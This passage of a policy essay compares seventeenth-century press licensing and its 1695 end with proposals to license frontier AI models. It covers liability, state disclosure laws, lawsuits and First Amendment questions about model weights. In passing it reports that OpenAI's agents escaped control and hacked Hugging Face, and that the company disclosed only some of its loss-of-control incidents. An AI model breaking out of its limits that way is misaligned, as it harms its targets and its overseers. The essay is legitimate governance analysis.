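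Howard's argument leaves out the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. An attacker with the same model can find the same flaw on the same day, and needs only one that the defenders haven't fixed. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job.

In software, defenders have some advantages. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured them because they are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. They can also search their own code before they release it. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that models like Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a copy of its research platform, and found and fixed a fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

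Flaws may even become scarce. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is a modern form of Milton's third premise, since curl's developers had strengthened the program by looking for faults for years. Most software has been checked far less, however, and Epoch AI thinks that if everyone had a model like Mythos, companies would need to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

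Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in exploiting known flaws, which makes the balance between attackers and defenders harder to judge. Defenders can exploit a suspected flaw to confirm that it is real, which saves programmers a great deal of time otherwise wasted on false alarms. The improvement probably helps well-staffed companies defend themselves, but it probably also helps criminals attack everyone else.

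The defensive case is much weaker for biology than for software, because nobody can send out a biological fix overnight. A general-purpose model may be good at both programming and biology, and an official can't release one skill while withholding the other unless the safeguards hold. For a hosted model, giving defenders early access and tightening the filters on biology seems a reasonable compromise. For an open-weight model, the official can't allow the defensive benefits without also allowing the biological risks.

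Early access also creates a privileged group. Milton complained that Parliament was setting "an oligarchy of twenty engrossers" over knowledge, and whoever chooses which defenders get early access has a similar power. A large bank is likely to get it, but a small hospital may not.

### From capabilities to opinions

A government that licenses only dangerous capabilities could later use the licensing office to control opinions. Milton predicted that a government startled by unlicensed pamphlets would soon fear private religious meetings, and then every Christian meeting. He also argued that consistent licensers would have to inspect songs, dances, clothes and every lute in the country. England never licensed lutes, so this expansion isn't inevitable. But Milton was right that the Catholic lists of banned books had spread beyond heresy to subjects the censors disliked.

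An AI licence could follow the same course if the law defined "capability" too broadly. A tester checks a model's hacking ability by seeing whether an attack works. If the law also covered the ability to persuade or mislead people, the tester would have to find out whether people had changed their minds, and then decide which changes were bad. The licence would again depend on the reader's judgement, and Milton's argument would apply to it in full.

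Secrecy makes this kind of misuse hard to detect. The Atlantic Council article on Fable 5 points out that the public never saw the criteria for the shutdown, and Krikorian reports that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while officials carried out the order. There is no public evidence that the government objected to anything Fable 5 wrote about politics, but it could have sent Anthropic the same letter if it had.

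Companies can have a similar effect without any official taking part. Howard cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that if licensing left only a handful of companies able to build the best models, those companies would define the boundaries of acceptable speech. Each company already decides which subjects its chatbot will discuss, but this matters less while users can switch to a model with different rules.

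Legislators could reduce the danger by limiting licensing tests to harms that can be detected without anyone judging whether a text is true or persuasive. Hacking meets this standard fairly well. So does help with biological weapons, because experts can judge whether instructions would work whatever the user's opinions. The rule would exclude political persuasion and misinformation, which don't meet the standard, and so would leave out some harms that worry people, including automated propaganda. It also wouldn't stop an official from delaying a hacking test until a company changed how its chatbot discussed an election. To make that harder, the law would also need to set a deadline for the test and require the result to be published.

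## The end of licensing in 1695 and liability for harm after release

Milton wanted Parliament to let people publish first and punish harmful books afterwards. England adopted roughly that system in 1695, although the members of Parliament who ended licensing mostly gave reasons different from his.

### Why the Commons let the Act expire

A Commons committee recommended renewing the Licensing Act in January 1695, but the House rejected renewal on 11 February without a counted vote. The Lords put the Act back into the bill, the Commons sent them eighteen reasons for removing it, and the Lords gave way on 18 April. Edward Clarke, the MP for Taunton and a friend of the philosopher John Locke, had presented the reasons to the Commons. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government*, finds striking parallels between them and a memorandum Locke wrote in 1694.

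Locke mentioned the "liberty to print", but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". The Company held the exclusive right to print the classical Latin authors, and he complained that its editions were badly printed, full of errors and too expensive. He thought it absurd that anyone alive could own the works of authors who had died before Europe had printing. For newer books, he suggested ending the publisher's right 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

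The Commons repeated the complaint about the classics and added that scholars couldn't import better foreign editions. Many of their other objections also concerned trade, including the cap on master printers and the duty to hire idle journeymen. A bookbinder risked a heavy fine for stitching a pirated book, though he couldn't know who had printed it. They also objected that a royal messenger with a warrant could search any house he suspected of holding unlicensed books, by day or night. Judges could impose any punishment short of death or maiming.

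Only the first of the Commons' reasons dealt with whether licensing had worked. The Commons thought it hadn't, because the Act set no penalty for sedition itself and left the courts to punish it under the common law, which they could do without the Act. The Victorian historian Macaulay noted that the Commons never discussed whether unlicensed printing was good or bad in principle.

Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, points out that most of these arguments were already familiar, and attributes their success in 1695 to economic and political changes. Fewer people accepted that the king could grant exclusive trading rights, and new institutions of public credit, which date from 1694, needed reliable news to reach investors. These changes would explain why Parliament renewed the Act in 1693 but not two years later, though this explanation is hard to test.

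Parliament could have answered many of the eighteen objections by redrafting the law to set a fee and a deadline, define "offensive" and remove the Stationers' privileges. The end of press licensing is therefore good evidence that a badly designed licensing system provokes opposition, but weaker evidence that Parliament had come to think licensing wrong. An AI licensing system that avoided these faults might last much longer.

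### How control changed form

The Commons still intended to regulate the press, and on the day they rejected the old Act, they appointed a committee under Clarke to draft a new one. Its bill would have kept licensing for books on divinity, law, history and affairs of state, but not for those on science, medicine or art. It failed mainly because it gave the Stationers no property in their titles. Clarke and another friend told Locke that the bishops had joined the campaign for property because "property" was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill was the first of twelve attempts in ten years to regulate the press by statute. Only one succeeded, a law against blasphemy.

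After licensing ended, the government turned to prosecution. In May 1695 the Lords Justices, who governed while William III was abroad, declared that the courts could still punish seditious libel. According to an essay from the publisher Gale, this crime came to include almost any written criticism of the monarch or the government. The Secretaries of State issued warrants to arrest suspects, and either House of Parliament could jail a printer for reporting its debates. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, but not from punishment afterward.

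Two statutes replaced other parts of the old system. The copyright act of 1710 gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. From 1712 a stamp duty added a halfpenny or a penny to the cost of each copy of most newspapers. Some publishers expanded to six pages so that their papers would count as pamphlets, which carried a much lower tax, until Parliament closed the loophole in 1725. Developers can avoid regulation in a similar way by training a model just below a compute threshold.

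### Defoe's plan to make someone answerable

Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satirical pamphlet. The next year, in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press*, he argued against bringing back the licenser. He warned that whichever party appointed the licenser could publish its own side and refuse all replies, and that a bribe of "two or three Guineas" would make any book seem loyal. But he admitted that licensing had one serious excuse, which was that officials often couldn't find the author of an illegal book after it was published.

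He proposed that every book carry the name of its author, printer or bookseller, and that the law treat anyone who sold a book without a name as its author. Booksellers would then refuse anonymous books, just as sensible dealers refuse goods that might be stolen. They would only have to check that a book carried a name, not judge its contents. Locke had earlier suggested making the printer answerable unless he could produce the person who gave him the text.

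Defoe also wanted Parliament to list what was illegal to print and to set the punishments. He compared a good law to a buoy that marks a hidden rock. Courts had fined one author twenty shillings (£1) and another a thousand marks (about £667) for the same crime, and Defoe thought the author who received the smaller fine was guiltier.

When a model runs on a company's own servers, finding who is answerable for it is easy. But someone can alter an open-weight model and publish the new version anonymously. Defoe's rule would make the website that distributes such a model, or the cloud company that runs it for customers, answerable as if it had trained the model. Websites would then probably insist on knowing who uploads models. The rule wouldn't cover copies that people pass to each other directly, and even if a hobbyist were named, they couldn't pay for a disaster.

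### Laws that require disclosure

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law relied partly on liability. SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies on disclosure instead. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away liability provisions and weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

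New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heaviest duties, like those of SB 53, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York requires these developers to register with the state. Illinois has a third law, which also takes effect in 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, though many of the documents go to regulators instead of the public.

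| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as passed in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

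All three let a company release a model without asking, though the European Commission can order it to withdraw the model afterwards.

The American fines, listed for New York in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), are tiny for a leading company. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be almost $2 billion. Publicity may deter a company more than the American fines, but New York has limited it by exempting companies' incident reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Enforcement will depend mostly on officials, and in November the state's attorney general set up a unit for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to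 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Disclosure laws also miss incidents that don't fit their definitions. SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The New York law has the same limit. The limit looks like a mistake, because a near miss can be the most useful thing for a regulator to hear about.

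In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). California may be moving part of the way from punishment afterwards to permission in advance, the reverse of England's change in 1695. Ziosi (2026, *Trust but Verify*) expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

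### The lawsuits of 2026

People harmed by AI can also sue a company in tort if it was careless (negligence) or, sometimes, if it sold a defective product, even if it was careful (strict liability). A state can sue over a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares.

Florida used all three in June, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. It brought ten counts and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General accused the company of putting speed and profit ahead of users' safety and ignoring repeated expert warnings. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users, such as encouraging self-harm.

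California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a spokesman for OpenAI as replying that the state seems to be singling out one company over a problem that every major lab has found.

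Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits it made from the alleged violations. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it counted a million misled users instead, the penalty would be $5 billion. Defoe complained that authors never knew what punishment to expect, and an AI company facing this law could make the same complaint.

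Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing any new models. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on the same California law against unfair competition. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is presumably why the nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

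This suit uses liability law to seek a ban in advance. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the five companies would be worse off than under most licensing proposals, which would at least let them apply for a licence. A judge would also have to decide when the companies could start again, without a testing agency's staff or equipment. But both sides would argue in public and the losers could appeal, neither of which was true of the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5.

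### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell set out a way to choose between regulation and liability in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He asked four questions:

1. Do companies know more about the risks than officials do? If so, liability has the advantage, because companies can choose the best precautions themselves.
2. Could companies pay for all the harm they might cause? If not, the threat of damages won't make them careful enough, and regulation has the advantage.
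3. Would companies often escape a lawsuit? If so, regulation again has the advantage.
4. Which system costs less to run? Usually it is liability, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators must check everyone.

AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. But OpenAI evidently didn't foresee what its agents would do to Hugging Face, and a government may know more than any company about who is trying to build a biological weapon. The law can also narrow this gap. Officials can learn what a company promised from its published safety plan, for instance, and a victim can use the plan as evidence in court if the company didn't follow it.

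The ability to pay is a much bigger problem. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

Suppose a safety measure would cost $500 million a year and halve the risk. It would spare the public $5 billion a year in expected harm, but it would save the company only $50 million in expected liability. A company that thought only about lawsuits wouldn't pay for it.

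A large AI company has more to lose from a lawsuit than a small one. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May would nearly cover a trillion dollars in damages on paper, but much of that value would vanish after a disaster of that size. The threat of damages is weakest for a small company that has caught up with the frontier cheaply, yet legislators exempt small companies from safety rules to protect competition. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

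Whether a company could escape a lawsuit depends on how it released the model. A provider that runs its own model keeps records that may connect the model to an attack. If criminals use an altered copy of an open-weight model, the victims may never learn which model it was, or a court may blame only the criminals. If victims won in only a quarter of cases, the expected liability in the example would fall to $25 million. Courts could make up for this by quadrupling the damages, but this wouldn't work against a company that can't pay the original amount.

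Administrative costs matter less here than in most industries because a regulator would have few companies to check. Khan's estimate for CAISI, about $100 million a year, is small next to an expected harm of $10 billion.

By these criteria, liability works well for ordinary harms, such as a leaked database or dangerous medical advice, where the victim can find the company and the company can pay, but it works badly for catastrophes. Shavell thought that a society would often need both systems, and that seems right for frontier AI.

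### Insurance and near misses

Supporters of liability can reply that the law should make AI companies buy insurance. Suppose that the company in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover. The insurer would expect to pay out

1% × $50 billion = $500 million a year

and would charge at least that much. It would have a strong reason to inspect the company and to offer a lower premium for better safety. Unlike a licenser, it would lose money if it refused every customer.

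Even so, the company's assets and cover would total $60 billion, or 6% of the possible harm. The safety measure would now save the company about $300 million a year, still less than it costs. The company would break even on the measure only if its assets and cover totaled $100 billion.

Insurers might not sell that much cover. American operators of nuclear power stations buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, with federal law capping their total liability at about $16 billion. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to help them set prices, as they do with millions of car accidents. A flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day.

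Courts could instead charge companies for near misses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a disaster too large for the company to pay for. In the example without insurance, the company escapes paying for $9.9 billion of expected harm each year. With one near miss a year, the court would need to charge it about that much, which is nearly everything it is worth. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so a hack that did $10 million of damage would usually bring less than $100 million in punitive damages. That is far less than $9.9 billion, though it might still make the company more careful.

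### Ball's safe harbour

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system that would shield developers from some liability. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. If a developer chose one of these bodies and met its standards, victims couldn't sue it in tort when a customer misused its model. Ball argues by analogy that people don't sue the telephone company when a swindler calls them.

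The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and it wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball thought that OpenAI should probably face liability if, for example, one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people on the internet. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was fairly similar, so his plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI from paying for it.

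It is reasonable to give up liability for catastrophes in exchange for better precautions against them, because a company's expected damages are too low to deter it anyway. The public loses more by giving up liability for ordinary harms, where lawsuits work well. Ball also suggests that the protection might apply only to harm below some limit, perhaps $500 million. For a company that couldn't pay damages above the limit, this would remove liability for smaller harms, where it works, and keep it for larger ones, where it doesn't. The limit makes more sense for the richest companies, because they could pay several billion dollars.

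Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that such private verifiers would be independent, because the companies they assess would pay them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless verifier's authority, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified. That is a powerful threat, but officials may hesitate to punish several innocent companies for one verifier's mistake.

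A press licence did not reliably protect authors from punishment after publication. A licenser had approved William Prynne's *Histriomastix*, an attack on stage plays that seemed to insult the queen, but in 1634 the Star Chamber ordered Prynne's ears cropped and fined the licenser too.

### Was punishment milder after 1695?

The end of licensing didn't clearly make punishment milder for printers who angered the government. The government hanged John Twyn in 1664 for treason, not for printing without a licence. That year, the court also tried a printer and two booksellers over two other books, and Chief Justice Hyde told them that only the king's mercy had saved them from a capital charge (Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *February 19*). The government hanged William Anderton in 1693, while licensing was still in force, and John Matthews in 1719, long after it had lapsed. Matthews had printed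 a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts, and Ex-Classics' *The Newgate Calendar* records his crime as high treason too.

Most offenders faced a charge of seditious libel instead. Judges could imprison them indefinitely, fine them heavily and demand an expensive bond for good behaviour. Defoe complained that juries decided only the facts, usually whether the accused had published the book, while the judge decided whether it was a libel. A printer therefore couldn't predict which books would get him into trouble.

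Printers of harmless books faced much less risk. D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items from 1668 and found a licence in only 52, about 11%. A few of the others didn't need one, but most were probably illegal. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license everything, and used the lack of a licence to act against books it disliked for other reasons. After 1695 it had to argue that the book itself was criminal. According to Deazley, it rarely tried during the next fifteen years unless Parliament insisted or the criticism was especially hostile.

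AI developers could expect a similar change if governments chose liability over licensing. Most models would reach the public sooner, and officials could no longer punish a company just for lacking a permit. But a company could still be ruined if its model did serious harm, and it might not know beforehand what a court would consider careless, so some companies would hold back useful models. A cautious developer might prefer a licence if it gave protection from lawsuits.

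Selective enforcement could also survive a move from licensing to liability. An attorney general with a broad law against unfair business practices can choose which company to sue, much as Charles II's ministers could choose which unlicensed printer to prosecute. A law that marks the danger in advance, like Defoe's buoy, would help with both problems. Legislators could specify which failures bring a penalty and whether courts count violations by incident or by user, so that a company would know before a release whether it was risking $400,000 or $5 billion.

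## The legal rule against prior restraint and AI model weights

After 1695, Parliament could have restored press licensing with an ordinary law. The United States turned the English experience into a constitutional rule that ordinary laws can't override. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press", and American judges have long read those words with press licensing in mind. A law that requires permission to publish model weights will be hard to defend in court if the weights are speech. Otherwise, the history of press licensing is only an argument that legislators may ignore.

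### From Blackstone to the Pentagon Papers

Blackstone objected that licensing made one man the "arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points" in learning, religion and government. He was content to let the state punish authors after publication. James Madison and other Americans thought his definition of press freedom was too narrow, because a government could make that freedom worthless by punishing harmless publications. Madison also wanted the press protected from the legislature, whereas English law protected it only from the executive.

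In 1931 the Supreme Court built on this history in a case about the *Saturday Press*, a viciously anti-Semitic Minneapolis newspaper published by Jay Near and Howard Guilford. It accused the police of conniving with gangsters, and Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* recounts that the newspaper's stories helped to convict a local gangster. Minnesota law allowed a judge to close any "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and the state's courts closed this one. The Supreme Court overturned the closure by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, which he traced to the English struggle against the licenser. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a government at war stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

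Justice Pierce Butler objected in dissent that Minnesota hadn't licensed anything. Blackstone had attacked officials who decided in advance what people could print, whereas Minnesota acted through a court against a newspaper that had already been published. Butler was probably right about the history, but his point helps opponents of AI licensing, because a law that makes a company wait for an official's permission is much closer to what Blackstone condemned than the law the Court struck down was.

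In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused because the government hadn't overcome the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. Lawyers often quote a stricter test from the case, under which the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how to restrict dangerous AI, treats this as the Court's own rule. But only two of the nine justices put it that way, so it is unclear how much proof a majority would demand.

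### Maryland's film censors

The Court has never banned all licensing of expression. In 1961 it declined to strike down Chicago's requirement that cinemas submit films before showing them. Soon afterwards, a Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's Board of Censors. The state convicted him, although it admitted that the Board would have approved the film.

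In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Justice William Brennan overturned the conviction and set out the safeguards that a film licensing law needs:

1. The censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
2. Within a brief period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court decides may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
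3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. It set no deadline for the Board, and an exhibitor who disagreed with the Board's decision had to start the lawsuit. In the only reported appeal whose length was known, the first court ruling took four months and the film's final victory took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the Board in all three reported cases, which Brennan thought illustrated the danger of leaving the decision to someone whose "business is to censor". Perhaps only exhibitors with strong cases had bothered to appeal, but that would support another of his points, that delay and expense can make a censor's decision final in practice.

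Freedman could challenge the law even though he had never applied for a licence and would have received one. An AI company might be able to do the same if a licensing law covered speech, though it would risk a penalty if it lost.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has rarely persuaded a court to stop a publication in advance, but it succeeded in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine argued that the information was already public, but Judge Robert Warren blocked the article that March.

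Warren explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But only five countries had one, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who had left an elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

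If he wrongly stopped the article, he reasoned, he would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help to cause a nuclear war. Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated the technical details like the troop movements in Hughes's wartime exception.

Supporters of AI licensing rely on much the same argument. Its weakness in both cases is that it compares how bad the two mistakes would be with little regard for how likely each one is. To judge the danger, Warren had to rely on written statements by distinguished experts who flatly disagreed.

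Other publications then printed the secret, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The H-Bomb Case* says the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it doesn't bind other judges.

A ban on publishing a model's weights might last longer than the ban on Morland's article. His readers could piece together the same ideas from other sources, but nobody can reconstruct a company's secret weights that way. A rival would have to steal them or train a similar model.

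### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department refused to license either. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that requiring a licence for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

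In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein because it considered source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to be speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. The district court had also protected object code, but the panel's ruling covered only source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

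The 1999 ruling left open whether object code is speech, though Mark and Scher mistakenly read it as deciding that it isn't. This matters because weights resemble object code more than source code. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government let Bernstein publish before the larger panel could decide. The most famous authority for the slogan "code is speech" therefore binds no court, including those in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

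Two later rulings still bind some courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee must follow this ruling.

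In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally.

*Corley* is probably a better guide to an AI case than *Bernstein*, because the publisher in *Corley* won the argument about speech and still lost the case. Courts have often ruled similarly since. In 2008 a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the copyright law behind *Corley* was not aimed at expression, though it sometimes made expression harder. None of these cases involved model weights, and the Supreme Court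 has never decided whether software is speech.

### Are weights speech?

A law about AI could restrict the human-written code that trains or runs a model, its weights, its answers, or people's access to it on a company's servers. These need separate treatment because a court could protect one and not another.

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that serve mainly to make a computer do something. Even an expert can't understand them without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated tools.

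He also answers the objection that weights are speech because they "express" information about the model. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that a padlock is the best explanation of how that padlock works. That does not make the padlock speech, just as robbing a bank is not speech about bank robbery.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. If a developer publishes weights to protest regulation, he thinks a court should give the act some protection. The more important exception applies if a ban on distributing weights stops people from using a model to speak or learn. He compares this to banning a video game, which would be unconstitutional even if the game's object code isn't speech. In 2024 he thought this exception mattered little because most users reached models through company servers. It matters more now that many American programmers depend on open-weight models,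 because even the companies that host those models need the weights.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended California's proposed SB 1047 on similar grounds in the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that a safety law restricts weights because of what they do. They say a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry summer, even though protesters then can't burn effigies. Although they doubt that weights are speech, they think the law would violate the First Amendment if officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

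According to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because humans write and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also think secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend than a licence for models, because banning a scientific paper is the kind of restraint that the Supreme Court rejected in 1971. That is a serious problem for any plan to preserve a compute threshold by restricting research on efficiency.

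In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers algorithms mostly instructions, which governments have more freedom to regulate, but he argues that a language model's weights encode an enormous collection of human speech that its developers chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He adds that the law protects the music on a compact disc even though people can't read the disc's data, just as they can't read weights.

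Paradis's comparison to a compact disc is his weaker argument. A CD player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote and that its developer may reject. Paradis admits that models don't convey particular ideas as an ordinary sentence does, but he thinks current law doesn't require them to.

His argument about editorial choice is better. If officials refused a licence because a developer had used too many left-wing newspapers, they would be controlling opinion, whatever the legal status of the weights. But refusing one because the model can break into a hospital's computers doesn't depend on the developer's point of view. So the reason for the refusal may matter more than whether weights in general are speech.

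### Outputs and access

Barthold thinks a model's answers are obviously speech. A federal court in Florida was less sure when a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The judge wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and let the case continue. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the remark.

Barthold relies mainly on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to confirm to the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda. Americans thus had a right to receive it, even though its authors were abroad. Barthold warns that if AI answers had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to discuss slavery or Gaza.

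Even Peter Salib, who argues that these answers are not protected speech, thinks the First Amendment gives them some weaker protection. He compares a chatbot to a loudspeaker. A loudspeaker isn't a speaker, but a government still can't restrict loudspeakers however it likes. He and Barthold would both strike down a ban on chatbots that criticise the government. They would probably disagree more about a law that required a chatbot to refuse medical questions.

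If weights were speech, *Lamont* might also protect Americans who want to download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. A ban on foreign weights would then look uncomfortably like Parliament's ban on English books from Amsterdam. But the government's reason would matter. Post office censors feared that readers would believe propaganda, whereas a ban on weights might be meant to prevent attacks on computer networks.

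The order against Fable 5 restricted access to a running model, not its weights. Restricting the weights might have been easier to defend under the First Amendment, because weights are a file of numbers, while cutting off access stops people from asking questions and reading the answers. The government could reply that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but that argument wouldn't apply to foreigners living in America, whom the order also covered.

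The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 notes that export law exempts widely published software, an exemption that reflects First Amendment values. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar exemption for published weights in the Biden administration's rule on weights. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them for the whole world. To control open-weight models, officials would have had to remove the exemption and address the free speech question directly.

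The First Amendment could also limit regulation of the documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that rules about their contents raise a free-speech problem. These documents are in ordinary English, so a court would have little trouble recognising them as speech.

### A model licence under Freedman's rules

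Nobody can say with confidence how the Supreme Court would classify weights. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume a high level of free-speech protection, and Vagle would build such protections into any licence for weights regardless of how they are classified. This caution is sensible because a court that later decided weights are speech might otherwise strike down the whole licensing system just when the government needed it.

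Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks or help make a biological weapon, and a company applied for one on 1 March.

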